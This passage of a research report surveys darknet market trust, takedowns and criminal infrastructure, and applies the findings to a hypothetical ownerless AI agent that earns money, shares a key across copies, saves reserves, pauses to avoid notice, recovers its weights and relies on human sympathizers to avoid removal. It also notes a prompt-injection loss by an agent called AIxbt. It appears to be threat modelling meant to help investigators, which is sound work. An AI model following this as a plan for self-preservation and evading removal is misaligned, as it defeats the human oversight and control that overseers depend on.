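| Ratings | Buyers score their purchases, so a cheat loses future sales | Sellers rate themselves, slander rivals or start again under a new name |
| Vendor deposit | The market can keep the money of a seller who cheats | The seller takes more from buyers than the deposit is worth |
| Escrow | A third party holds the payment until the goods arrive | The third party keeps the money |
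| Payment needing several signatures | Two out of three (buyer, seller and market) must approve the payment | Two of them collude, or the software doesn't work |
| Guarantor | A person or firm known to both sides holds the payment and settles disputes for a fee | The guarantor cheats or favours one side |

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first successful darknet market, a trading website that people reach through the Tor network. It combined ratings with escrow. According to Soska and Christin (2015), *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, the buyer usually pays the market, which tells the seller to ship the goods and passes on the money once the buyer confirms that they have arrived. If payment needs signatures from any two of the buyer, seller and market, the buyer and seller can complete it themselves even after the market has disappeared.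 Escrow was optional on AlphaBay, a later and larger market, where sellers could choose early payment instead, according to *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*.

Escrow also gives the market's operators a large sum to steal. In an exit scam, they close the site without warning and keep the money it holds. The administrator of Sheep Marketplace took $6 million in Bitcoin this way in November 2013, according to *Online Black-Markets*. Evolution's operators did the same in March 2015. Their site had advertised payments that required several signatures, but the feature didn't work properly and few people used it. Soska and Christin report that the victims had recovered almost nothing.

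Of the 35 markets that Soska and Christin visited, 14 ended in known or suspected exit scams. Police seized seven, and the owners of six closed them voluntarily. If a market charges 5% commission and typically holds ten days' worth of sales in escrow, the escrow is worth 200 days of commission. An operator who expects police to seize the market within six months would make more by stealing the escrow, provided the victims can't find him.

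### Huione Guarantee

Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language service on the messaging app Telegram owned by a Cambodian financial group, made a business of acting as guarantor. Merchants ran chat groups under its name and left a deposit that it could use to compensate customers they cheated. For a particular deal, the buyer and seller could instead use a private group with a member of Huione's staff. The buyer paid Huione, usually in the stablecoin USDT, and the staff released the money when both sides agreed the deal was complete.

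Huione said it took no part in the trades. Many of its merchants laundered money or supplied online scammers, and it handled billions of dollars before Telegram removed its channels in May 2025. Its parent company was publicly known and had other businesses. Customers therefore probably feared an exit scam less than they would have with an anonymous operator, but governments also had a company to act against.

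An AI agent could in principle have used a service like this, because a merchant's deposit protects customers whoever the merchant is. But the agent would first have had to save enough money for the deposit, then leave it with people who could refuse to return it.

### Do good ratings pay?

Soska and Christin estimated sales on 16 darknet markets by counting the feedback that buyers left. For most of 2013 to 2015, the markets together sold $300,000 to $500,000 worth of goods a day. Trade on that scale suggests that ratings and escrow can hold off the collapse that would follow from Herley and Florêncio's argument, even with frequent exit scams. However, about 70% of sales were cannabis, ecstasy and cocaine products, which a buyer can judge fairly soon after they arrive and more easily than hacking or programming work.

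About 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods in total, while the top 1% accounted for just over half of all sales. An agent that costs $730 a month to run could operate for about six weeks on $1,000, even if it had no other expenses.

Ratings seem to explain some of the differences between sellers. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, found that Silk Road sellers with better rating histories charged more and sold faster than those with bad histories or none. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, describe a meta-analysis of research on online markets that found a good reputation had a positive effect overall, but in about 41% of the studies it had no effect on prices or lowered them.

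Part of the explanation may be that ratings matter more for some goods than for others. Holtkamp and colleagues examined 10,465 drug deals on Silk Road 3.1, a later market that reused the Silk Road name. Ratings affected prices more for ordinary street drugs than for prescription drugs, which buyers can partly check from photographs of the packaging and markings. If that explains the difference, ratings should matter a great deal to an agent selling services, because customers can't inspect those in advance either. Earlier research they review also suggests that ratings help mostly with first-time buyers, and that repeat customers rely on their own experience.

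Average scores do little to help buyers identify the best seller. For *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) followed the original Silk Road for about eight months. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8% of the 184,804 ratings he collected were four or five out of five stars. Most sellers may have been reliable, but when almost everyone has a high score, a buyer learns more from a seller's number of ratings, which a new seller doesn't have yet.

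In one online market, some established sellers had to open new accounts and lost their ratings. Their prices gradually fell by up to 9% on average and recovered after 12 or 13 weeks, about the time a new seller needed to earn a high rating. These sellers lost an average of about $4,800 each in revenue. A seller in that market who held much more than that in unprotected payments could therefore profit by vanishing with the money and opening a new account.

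### Taking a reputation to a new market

Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, note that darknet markets rarely last longer than a year. Sellers would therefore keep losing their ratings unless they could take their reputation to a new market.

Many sellers try to keep their reputation when they move to a new market by using PGP, a program for encrypting and signing messages. It gives each user a secret key for signing and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. If a seller on a new site can sign messages that match the old public key, customers know that the seller holds the old secret key. After the FBI seized Silk Road in October 2013, buyers used such keys to recognise sellers on other markets, and *Online Black-Markets* concludes that the sellers' reputations survived. That is a judgment about how the community behaved, and it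 doesn't show whether those sellers kept their prices or sales.

Keys also help outsiders link a seller's accounts. Soska and Christin used matching keys, similar usernames and a search engine for darknet markets to group 29,258 accounts into 9,386 sellers.

### What an AI vendor would have in its favour

An agent would find it easier to sell in these markets than to open a bank account or get onto a company's payroll. Customers don't expect to see a seller's face, and a signing key is free to make. The agent could answer messages at any hour, and if it sold only digital goods, it wouldn't need anyone to post parcels. Soska and Christin found that on four large markets, about half of the sellers with sales above $10,000 specialised in one type of product, and roughly a third of these specialists sold digital goods.

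But sellers of digital goods can easily cheat. *Criminal clickbait*, a study of advertisements for stolen data, describes buyers who can only guess at the quality of what they buy. Herley and Florêncio point out that a seller can also sell the same stolen password many times, leaving each buyer to compete with an unknown number of others. An AI agent could promise to sell something only once, but its customers couldn't check.

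### One key, several copies

Several copies of an agent could trade under one key. Each new copy would inherit the existing ratings instead of spending three months earning its own, so it could earn at the usual price from its first day. Being able to replace copies this quickly would also help the agent survive.

A signature shows a customer which key was used, but not which copy of the agent used it. Copies may behave differently if they have different memories or instructions, or if one of them runs a cheaper model. If five copies shared the orders equally and one stopped delivering, a fifth of all orders would fail and the whole account's ratings would suffer. Anyone who broke into a machine running one of the copies might also be able to steal the key and sell under the agent's name. Human gangs share accounts too, but copying a program is much easier than recruiting a new gang member.

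### Punishing a seller with no body

After the Sheep Marketplace exit scam, buyers and sellers traced the stolen Bitcoin, worked out who the administrator was and published his identity. They couldn't do that to an ownerless agent, which has no home address and can't go to prison. But the agent could still lose its deposit, its ratings and any payments in escrow, and if it needed the income, it would have reason to avoid losing them.

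These penalties work only on a seller that expects to stay in business. In the earlier example, an intolerant host removed each copy after 20 days on average. A copy that traded under its own key and expected to last only 20 days would have little reason to protect a rating that takes three months to build, and a sensible customer wouldn't pay it in advance. Human sellers can have the same problem, since half of those Soska and Christin tracked were active for 220 days or less. Copies that shared a key and a wallet would have more to lose by cheating, but investigators who found one copy could use the key to look for the others.

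### Cheap false accounts

Many markets accept a rating only after a purchase, so a seller who wants false ratings has to buy from itself. That costs little more than the market's commission. At 5%, fifty invented sales of $20 each would cost $50. People could do this before AI, but an agent could run many accounts at once and give each a different writing style. If buyers responded by ignoring ratings, honest newcomers, human or AI, would find it even harder to get started.

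Police could use false accounts too. Herley and Florêncio discussed a proposal to build up trusted accounts and then sell worthless goods through them. Suppose a stolen card number costs the thief $1 to obtain and earns its buyer $1.50 on average. If police offer one worthless number for every real one, the buyer's average falls to 75 cents, less than the thief's cost, so trade should stop. Herley and Florêncio doubted that police needed to do this in the chat channels, because the traders were already cheating one another.

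A market can make fake accounts more expensive by requiring a deposit for each one. LockBit's joining fee may have discouraged time-wasters in a similar way. But a deposit would also keep out an honest new agent with no money to spare.

### Can a smart contract replace trust?

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an agent could recruit suppliers who don't trust it. The agent puts the payment into a smart contract, whose code releases the money when the supplier meets certain conditions. The agent can't then refuse to pay. A criminal might therefore work for a customer he knew nothing about, and an honest company might sell computing power without realising that the buyer was an agent. If the agent offered a bounty for a crime, the contract could still pay out after somebody had shut the agent down.

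This argument concerns the agent as a customer. It comes from a position paper that describes no case in which an agent recruited a criminal this way. Marino and Juels also state that the arrangement works only if the contract can verify whether the supplier has done the job.

A smart contract can easily check that a job was done when the job is a payment on the same blockchain. It can also check a delivered file if the agent already has the file's hash, because the contract can compare the two and pay if they match. An agent could use this to recover a backup of its own weights. It couldn't buy a new program this way, because a program that hasn't been written yet has no known hash, though a contract could run some simple tests on the result.

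A smart contract can't verify the delivery of most services, such as a host keeping a server running for a month or a person passing an identity check on the agent's behalf. It would have to rely on an oracle, a service that reports outside events to the blockchain, and both sides would have to trust whoever runs the oracle not to lie or take bribes. They would then be in the same position as Huione's customers, who depended on its staff to decide when a deal was complete.

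Marino and Juels accept that the technology has other gaps. Exchanges can identify people who convert cryptocurrency, and anyone can read most blockchains. Some critics say the dangers already exist and only the perpetrator is new. Marino and Juels reply that agents can act on a larger scale than people and may pursue goals that nobody intended.

Irreversible payments can hurt the agent as well. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to send someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent $450,000 by mistake. Another, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 after an attacker inserted commands into its input. Criminals who discovered that an AI vendor could be tricked like this might decide that robbing it was more profitable than trading with it.

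## Does trade recover when a criminal market is taken down?

An AI vendor with good ratings could lose its income overnight if someone closed the market it sold on. Researchers use "displacement" to mean the movement of trade or users to other places after a takedown. A seller needs only small savings to get through a closure if customers reappear elsewhere within days, but the closure could put it out of business if they stay away for months.

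### How to tell whether trade has moved

Criminal markets don't publish accounts, so researchers have to rely on the traces that trade leaves.

| What researchers count | What it indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listings, the product pages on each market | How much is on offer | Whether anything sells, since a page can stay up after its seller stops trading |
| Buyers' feedback | Roughly how many sales there are | Sales without feedback, and false reviews |
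| Seller names and signing keys found on several markets | Which sellers moved | Sellers who changed both, or went to a market nobody was watching |
| Bitcoin payments to and from a market | How much money moves, and how many people send it | Other cryptocurrencies, and addresses nobody has linked to the market |

Growth on a rival market is, by itself, weak evidence that trade has recovered. Within six weeks of the FBI seizing Silk Road on 2 October 2013, the number of sellers had doubled on one rival, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) cite these figures in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* but point out that rivals can gain sellers while the trade as a whole shrinks. To measure displacement, researchers need figures for all the main markets from before and after the closure.

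### The general pattern

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) covers Bitcoin payments involving 31 markets from June 2011 to July 2019. In that time 24 closed. Police raided nine, the operators of 12 ran off with customers' money, and three closed voluntarily. After each closure, the total traded on all markets fell, then recovered in an average of nine days and a median of three.

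Those recovery times may be too short. The study detected recoveries with an indicator used by stock traders, which compares a 12-week weighted average with a 26-week one. The indicator is good at detecting when a trend turns upward, but trade can turn upward well before it returns to its old level.

ElBahrawy and colleagues also found that five days after a closure, the number of recently active users trading on another market was 85% of the number that would normally be expected to return. The median user who moved had traded $3,883, about ten times the $387 median for those who didn't. Closures therefore mainly drove away small customers, many of whom might have stopped anyway.

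In the first week, a single market took in an average of 66% of the people who moved. Leaving out Russian-language markets, that market was the largest surviving one in 41% of cases. Nobody has to organise the move, because buyers and sellers each want to be where the other is.

The analytics company Chainalysis supplied the data and decided which Bitcoin addresses belonged to the same user. Nobody can fully check those groupings, so one person may appear as several users.

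### The sellers who did not come back

On 5 November 2014, police in Europe and the United States launched Operation Onymous. They closed the markets Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra, along with several other sites, and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni compared those three markets with Agora and Evolution, two large markets that survived. They looked for sellers who had been active in the five weeks before the operation and were still selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

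| Where the seller had been active | Still selling after 4 weeks | Still selling after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 81% |
| On both kinds of market | 86% | 89% |

The 8% and the 85% in ElBahrawy and colleagues' study describe different people, so both can be true. Most people who send money to a market are buyers, who can move without losing a reputation. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni tracked sellers and matched them by name, so a seller who returned under a new name counted as gone.

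Most of the missing sellers probably didn't reopen under new names, though. If the missing sellers had all opened new accounts on Agora and Evolution, the number of new sellers there should have jumped, but it fell and didn't rise again until the start of 2015. Many must have waited, gone elsewhere or given up. Sellers who already had an account on a surviving market mostly carried on.

Sales recovered much better than the sellers did. Feedback across the five markets fell for nine weeks, then rebounded to about twice its level before the operation. Prices barely changed. Buyers became more cautious and concentrated their purchases on fewer sellers, so that would be a bad time for an unknown agent to start trading.

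The data come from a volunteer's copies of the markets' pages, which were incomplete and irregular, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on long-term trends instead of statistical tests. The markets had also been growing before the operation, so sales might have more than doubled without it.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets. It reports a drop of 627 sellers after the police takedown Operation Onymous, and a drop of 910 after the operators of the Evolution market disappeared with the money in March 2015.

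### When the police ran the market

On 20 June 2017, Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, a large market, and kept it running for nearly a month instead of closing it immediately. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, the biggest market at the time, without announcing it. Many AlphaBay users then moved to Hansa, as the police had planned. The police had turned off the encryption of private messages on Hansa, so they could read customers' addresses. They intercepted hundreds of deliveries, according to DutchNews.nl's *Police takeover of ‘dark web’ marketplace sends shock waves through underworld* (2017). On 20 July they closed Hansa and revealed the operation.

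The next refuge was Dream Market. Its forum had been gaining about 20 users a day and began gaining more than 60. For *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018), the researchers looked up the 220 sellers who joined in July and August, using a search engine that matched names and signing keys across markets. Half had sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, 8% on both, and 2% only on Hansa. The other 40% had no traceable history. (One sentence in the paper gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but this doesn't fit the paper's chart or its count of 131 sellers with a past.)

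Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of the 40% were established sellers who had dropped their old identities because they feared the police knew them. The timing supports this, because sellers from AlphaBay arrived soon after it closed, while arrivals from Hansa stopped almost as soon as the police revealed their operation, and sellers without a history kept coming. A few sellers tried to start afresh but gave themselves away, for example by using an old email address with a new key.

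The contrast between 50% and 2% exaggerates the effect, because Hansa was much smaller. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, AlphaBay handled about nine times as much money over its life as Hansa did. If Hansa's sellers had moved to Dream Market at the same rate as AlphaBay's, and the number of sellers was proportional to the money, about 12 of the 220 would have come only from Hansa, compared with the roughly four who did. The study also doesn't report how many sellers without a history joined in an ordinary month, and it covers only two months.

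Sellers lose a place to trade when any market closes, but after Hansa they also had to wonder whether the police had their messages and whether the next market was another trap.

That fear lasted, but it didn't keep people from trading. When Dream Market announced in 2019 that it was closing, users worried that police had infiltrated it or would run its successor, according to Drink and Drugs News (2019). They still flocked to the next working market, Wall Street Market, where newcomers lost money in a probable exit scam.

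### Successors that were ready

When a market closes, its users need a successor that suits them. Hydra, a Russian-language market unrelated to the market of the same name in Operation Onymous, had handled about $901 million in identified Bitcoin payments by July 2019, second only to AlphaBay. German police seized its servers in April 2022. ElBahrawy and colleagues had found that Russian-language markets were often among the largest but attracted few people from English-language markets that had closed, probably because of language and geography. Hydra's customers would have faced the same barrier in moving to English-language markets. The study ends too early to show how much of their trade came back.

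Huione Guarantee, the Chinese-language escrow service on Telegram, had arranged a successor in advance. In December 2024 Huione bought 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee. When Telegram banned Huione Guarantee on 13 May 2025, payments to it fell almost to zero and its merchants immediately moved to Tudou. By late June, Tudou had more than doubled its users and was taking in as much as Huione Guarantee had before the ban, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

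The group also kept some of the business. Tudou's merchants stored their money with Huione Pay, a related payment service. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that Huione Pay's volume rose 50% after the ban, then settled about 10% above its earlier level.

Telegram also banned a third service, Xinbi Guarantee, but it soon returned to the app. Its daily takings nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December 2025. In late December it began promoting a backup on another messaging app, SafeW. A month later the backup had about 18,600 subscribers, against 346,000 on Telegram, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Guarantee*. Most customers evidently saw no need to move. Tom Robinson of the analytics company Elliptic says Telegram took no further action against these markets after closing Huione Guarantee.

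Tudou's brief success ended in January 2026, when it stopped trading in its public Telegram groups after handling more than $12 billion, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace Halts Telegram Transactions After Processing Over $12 Billion* (2026). Payments had dropped suddenly after the arrest of Chen Zhi, head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, whom prosecutors accuse of running a vast investment scam. Prince Group denies wrongdoing. Elliptic expects Tudou's merchants and customers to spread across other markets.

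### Staff, reputation and fear

Experienced staff can speed up recovery. Former moderators of Silk Road opened Silk Road 2 five weeks after the original closed. The new market took in about $70 million in identified payments in its single year, half of what Silk Road had taken in over nearly three years.

A well-known name may be enough to revive a market. Police closed Crimenetwork, a leading German-language market, and arrested its administrator in December 2024. Within days, another man allegedly built new infrastructure and reopened the market under the same name. The new version attracted more than 22,000 users and over 100 sellers, and earned more than €3.6 million in commissions and fees, according to Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* (2026). That is roughly €200,000 a month, an incentive to reopen a market despite the risk. Police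 closed it again in May 2026 and arrested the man in Mallorca.

A portable reputation helps individual sellers more than it helps the market. Two thirds of the Dream Market newcomers with a traceable past had kept both their name and their key. Popular sellers have the most reason to move quickly. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, Waldner and Moeller's study of the closure of the market Flugsvamp 3.0, points out that waiting costs these sellers more revenue, while less popular sellers can wait to see where others go.

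Traders who keep a reputation also leave a trail that police can follow. In June 2025 police took down Archetyp, a drug market that had run for over five years, with more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in trade, according to Help Net Security's *Police shut down long-running dark web drug market* (2025). In November 2026 Europol announced that Operation TorNado had led to 354 arrests of people who had traded on Archetyp and four other markets that were already offline.

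The chance of arrest still looks small for an ordinary customer. Even if all 354 people arrested in Operation TorNado had used Archetyp, they would be about one in 1,700 of its users. Arresting the few sellers who account for most sales could matter more. Help Net Security's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026) reports that Europol's 2026 assessment of online crime still describes criminals moving quickly to new markets, which increasingly specialise in one kind of crime. No before-and-after count seems to exist for Archetyp's own sellers.

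### How much would an agent have to save?

An ownerless agent that sold through a single market would earn nothing from the day it closed until customers found the agent elsewhere. It might also lose any payments still in escrow. The reserve it would need is

*R* = *cd* + *e*

where *c* is the daily cost of running the agent, *d* the number of days without income and *e* the money lost in escrow. Suppose the agent costs the $24 a day estimated earlier, its sales only just cover that, and the market holds ten days of sales. Then *e* is $240.

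| Time without income | Where the figure comes from | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Average recovery in ElBahrawy and colleagues' study | $456 |
| 9 weeks | Slump in sales after Operation Onymous | $1,752 |
| 13 weeks | Time a seller in one market needed to earn a high rating under a new name | $2,424 |

The two longer cases are pessimistic, because sales slowed in those periods but didn't stop. Even so, an agent that barely breaks even might be unable to save these sums. If its income exceeded its costs by 10%, it would save $2.40 a day and need 190 days to save $456 and two years to save $1,752. Of the 24 markets that closed in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, 18 had lasted less than two years, so another closure could easily come before the agent had saved enough.

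The agent could reduce the risk by selling on several markets at once, like the sellers who mostly carried on after Operation Onymous. It could also pause during a slump. A human seller would still have living costs, but the agent could stop using its model and leave a simple program on a server to restart it later. At $25 a month, the price of an ordinary virtual server at MaxiDed, nine weeks of waiting would cost about $52, instead of $1,512 to keep running. A paused agent would start no new copies, but it would also give people little reason to complain about it.

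A market that police secretly ran would be more dangerous to the agent than one they had shut down. Police could read the agent's messages and follow its payments for weeks, and perhaps find the server it paid for. Afterwards the agent would have to choose between keeping a key that the police knew and switching to a new one with no ratings.

### Whose demand brings a market back?

Markets return because many people still want drugs, stolen data or laundered money, and whoever reopens one can earn a commission. Buyers don't need any particular seller. Only 8% of the sellers who had depended entirely on markets closed in Operation Onymous visibly returned within 12 weeks, yet sales doubled because buyers found other sellers.

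An ownerless agent is more like a single seller than a whole criminal market. If investigators removed every running copy, its customers could buy the same thing from another seller, and few would have a reason to restart the agent. How quickly markets recover is therefore poor evidence that a removed agent would come back, though it is better evidence that others, including other agents, would take over profitable work.

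The agent itself could return if investigators missed a copy, or if someone who kept its files wanted it running again. A devoted sympathizer might want this even if the agent had never sold anything.

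## Does relying on people make an operation easier to remove?

Police can't arrest or frighten an ownerless agent, but its human helpers have addresses and something to lose, so police can arrest, frighten or pay them. Some helpers will also lose interest on their own. However, each extra helper makes removal harder in other ways, because that person can hide the agent, vouch for it, or store a copy and restart it after everyone else has given up.

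### Links and spares

Suppose five people help an agent, and each has a 30% chance of dropping out within a year, independently of the others. If the agent needs all five, because one holds its bank account, another rents its server and so on, the chance that they are all still helping after a year is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each has a full copy and could keep the agent running without the others, the chance that at least one is still helping is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%.

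Most real arrangements would fall somewhere in between. If five people store copies of an agent but only one can receive its income, the agent loses that income when that person leaves, and a sixth copy wouldn't help. Investigators would therefore do best to look for a job that only one person does. Christina Chapman had such a job, and a single raid on her home exposed more than 90 laptops.

Spare helpers also create a risk, because any of them may talk. If each has a 5% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five helpers and 64% with twenty. The damage depends on what the informer knows. Someone who only stores a file can hand over little else, while someone who knows the other helpers could expose all of them. An agent could keep its helpers from knowing about one another, but then they couldn't vouch for one another.

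### The banks behind spam

The clearest evidence for putting pressure on a scarce intermediary comes from the spam trade. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced everything a spammer needs between sending an email and delivering the goods. The researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam and identified the companies that supplied the domain names and servers. They also placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and obtained payment details for 76 of them.

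Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Some other suppliers also had large shares, including a Russian registrar with almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of hosts. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took at least five days to get, even from firms that specialised in risky customers. The researchers kept ordering for another four months and saw only one new bank.

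The 95% figure is a share of spam, not sales, and it assumes that sites selling under the same brand used the same bank. The finding only suggested where pressure might work. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to a regularly updated list of foreign banks.

Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon tried something similar, placing test orders and reporting the merchant accounts to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks for two years by placing 429 successful orders, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

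Many sellers found another account. After an account with a complaint disappeared, the next successful order went through a different bank in 69% of cases, and in 21% no later order succeeded. For accounts that disappeared without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. The results also differed between the two trades:

| Trade | No later order succeeded, after a complaint | No later order succeeded, without a complaint |
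|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 4 of 32 accounts | 26 of 141 accounts |
| Pirated software | 6 of 16 accounts | 8 of 44 accounts |

Complaints made medicine sellers change banks but don't seem to have put more of them out of business. Software sellers did much worse, and within weeks one wrote on a forum that all the programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a manufacturer that complained about every seller and then about each new account. The numbers are small, though, and a Latvian bank that several software sellers used ran into unrelated trouble at the same time.

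Some surviving sellers adapted by asking customers for identity documents to keep investigators out, which also drove away real buyers. One marketer said only about 10% of his orders still went through. Other sellers labelled medicines as groceries or cosmetics, or stopped selling the products of companies that complained. In a later talk, McCoy (2016) described payment firms that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

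An agent that accepted cards would face similar losses on a smaller scale. High-risk payment firms commonly held back 10% of a seller's revenue for up to 180 days. An agent that took in $24 a day, enough to cover the running costs estimated earlier, could have $432 held back. Two weeks without an account would cost it another $336 in sales. The total of $768 is slightly more than a month's running costs, and an agent that barely broke even might not have that much.

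An agent funded by gifts or cryptocurrency would have no merchant account to lose. Sellers who tried Bitcoin in 2012 did badly, but more people use it now. Such an agent would more likely be limited by its access to the leading models and to clusters of data-centre processors.

### Arrests, sentences, takedowns and advertisements

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month, and many customers are gamers who want to disconnect an opponent. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined which police measures had reduced the number of attacks. They counted attacks using decoy machines and modelled the normal weekly total, allowing for growth and school holidays. Between June 2016 and April 2019, attacks fell well below that total five times.

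| When | What happened | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums, a large forum, closed the section where booters advertised | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | A court sentenced a British teenager for offences related to the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police took down one booter, Webstresser, and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
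| October 2018 | A court sentenced an author of the Mirai attack software, around the time of other police action | 40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

Court sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. Two of the falls began around a sentencing, but four other sentencings in the same period weren't followed by one. Arrests alone had no clear effect either. Police arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in September and early October 2016, but no separate fall in attacks followed. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter users, but attacks were already low after HackForums closed its booter section, so nobody can tell whether the arrests helped.

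Removing several sites together worked better than removing one. In December 2018, the FBI disabled seven working services, including two of the three largest. Growth didn't resume until March, when one of them returned under a similar name.

The longest fall came after HackForums, a private website, closed its booter section. Its owner closed the section after speaking by phone with an FBI agent. The forum had also attracted unwelcome attention a few weeks earlier, when somebody published Mirai's code there.

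Warnings may also have worked. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google ads telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had risen throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. The British teenager was sentenced at about the same time, but attacks in Britain fell for only three weeks afterwards.

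None of this was a controlled experiment. Collier and colleagues looked for falls in attacks and then matched them to events, and with this many events, some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell significantly in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, where booter customers have less reason to fear extradition.

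Later operations had weaker results. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a wave of takedowns in December 2022 reduced attacks by 20% to 40% for about six weeks. Another wave in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect, and the two largest booters survived both. *Taking Down Booters* argues that police can still do lasting harm to the market by making customers wonder whether the next booter is a police site.

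Booter customers are a poor guide to sympathizers. A teenager who wants to win a game can easily find something else to do, and may not know he is breaking the law. The results are more relevant to people who would help an agent casually, such as somebody who lends it an account for a few dollars.

### Who does the boring work?

People also leave criminal businesses for more ordinary reasons than arrest. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 paper by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, drew on 11 interviews with people who ran booters and on posts from forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious upkeep. They rented and configured servers, answered customers who couldn't work the site, and moved everything when a hosting company banned them. Moderators on criminal forums read vast numbers of posts and deleted spam, often for about $20 a month or for nothing.

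Few competent people want to manage a booter's servers, and when one quits, the service can quickly lose its reputation and customers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues' slides for *Booting the booters* therefore recommend that police target server managers. These managers have useful skills, but their work is dull and earns them little respect from other hackers, so it may not take much to make them stop.

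An AI agent could remove this weakness. It could notice a ban at any hour, rent another machine and move the site without getting tired of the work. Criminals have already begun to delegate such work. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues found forum users giving agents dull administrative jobs. A booter run this way would no longer depend on a worker who might burn out, but the police would also have one fewer person to question.

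The savings would depend on the job. The $730 a month estimated earlier for running an agent would pay 36 moderators at $20 each, so an agent would have to do a lot of moderating to be worth the money. It would be more useful as a server manager, because those are hard to find at any price. The agent might also rely on a company's model, and the company could notice what it was doing and cut off its access.

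For an ownerless agent, the more important change is that people would have less to do. The agent would still need somebody to pass an identity check, receive a parcel or hold a bank account, but these jobs take little time. A sympathizer who only pays a bill each month is much less likely to burn out than one who has to repair a server every weekend. Fewer helpers would therefore lose interest and quit, so investigators would have to find more of them. AI could help find them too, for example by reading the abuse complaints that hosting staff don't have time for.

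### How investigators found Ross Ulbricht

Ross Ulbricht founded Silk Road and ran it as "Dread Pirate Roberts". The Tor network hid the site's location, so an American tax investigator, Gary Alford, searched the ordinary web for the earliest mentions of the site. He found a forum post from January 2011 by a user called "altoid". The same user had advertised a job on another forum later that year and asked applicants to email an address that contained Ulbricht's full name.

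Meanwhile, Jared Der-Yeghiayan, a Homeland Security agent, had persuaded one of Silk Road's moderators to give him her account. He worked for Ulbricht under her username in the summer of 2013, and nobody on the site seems to have noticed. On 1 October 2013 he messaged Ulbricht asking him to log in and check something, while FBI agents waited in and around a public library in San Francisco. They seized Ulbricht's laptop while it was unlocked. It contained a journal, accounts and long records of his chats with staff.

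This case shows how police usually use an informer. They identify someone in the group and offer that person lighter treatment in return for information or access. If the informer keeps working, or an officer takes over the informer's account, the others have no reason to become suspicious. An undercover officer can also join as a new customer or supplier, which takes longer because the officer has to earn trust.

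Infiltration can also corrupt the investigators. In January 2013 agents arrested Curtis Green, a Silk Road employee who then cooperated. Shaun Bridges, a Secret Service agent on the case, used Green's access to steal Bitcoin from the site. Carl Force, an undercover drug enforcement agent, secretly sold Ulbricht information about the investigation. Both agents later went to prison.

An agent might be easier to infiltrate than a human gang in one respect, because it would have trouble telling a real volunteer from a police officer offering it a free server. Whoever ran that server could probably read the agent's memory, follow its payments and learn which other machines it used, unless the agent ran inside a sealed processor. Dutch police similarly learned a great deal about Hansa's users by running the market themselves.

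But arresting one administrator would affect an agent less than it affected Silk Road. Police needed Ulbricht because he controlled the site and his laptop held much of the evidence. If a sympathizer is only one of several people with a copy of the agent, arresting her removes that copy and perhaps shows police where to look next.

Police could also pose as the agent, since people would know it only through text. Posing as a frightened AI asking for shelter would quickly identify people willing to help. It would also tempt some people who would never have gone looking for an agent to shelter, and an American court might regard that as entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit.

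### What would reach each kind of helper?

The evidence for these measures varies greatly, and nobody has tested any of them on people who were helping an ownerless agent.

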